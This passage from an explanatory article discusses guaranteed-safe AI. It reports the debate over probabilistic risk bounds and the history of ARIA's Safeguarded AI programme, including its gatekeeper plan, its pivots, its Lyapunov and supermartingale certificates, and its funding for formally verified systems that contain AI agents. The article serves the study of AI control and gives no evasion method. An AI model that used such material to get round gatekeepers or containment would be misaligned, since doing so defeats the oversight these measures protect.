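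The two sides also disagree about how useful a probabilistic guarantee would be. Supporters stress that they are promising a bound on risk, not zero risk. Critics respond that a 1 per cent chance of releasing a bioweapon is hardly reassuring, and that proving even a weak bound would take almost as detailed a model as proving a strong one. Prajna's results suggest that this second claim doesn't hold in general, since larger certificates gave steadily better bounds for the same model. But the critics are probably right that weakening the bound doesn't help with a danger that nobody can model at all.

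### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. By April 2025, nine research teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

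The programme then changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop AI specialised in writing models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the required skills anyway. The programme later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications. That work was meant to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false.

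Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, has since replaced him as director, and he remains as an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, and on using those tools for cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

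The revised plan still relies on the methods of differential equations. Ammann expects that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be unattainable, and proposes learned certificates modeled on Lyapunov functions instead. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes a project on supermartingale certificates. Like Prajna's stochastic barrier certificates, these use a quantity whose expected value never increases. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining the Lyapunov functions of a system's parts.

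On the physical side, the results so far are preparatory, and the toolkit is still under construction. ARIA highlights a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains that has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising applications. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test these applications.

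Most new money is going to security. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that widely used software and hardware are correct, including systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. A further call, with an October 2026 deadline, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Ammann recounts a good precedent from an earlier American programme, in which software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter designed to carry a crew.

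Security software suits the four-premise argument better than chatbots or epidemics do. Its designers can often specify what it should do and write it in a form that makes proof easier, and its environment consists largely of other programs. Even so, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The funding terms in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* require each team to state which attacks its proof covers and what it assumes. A separate team then attacks the finished system and may try anything the proof left out.
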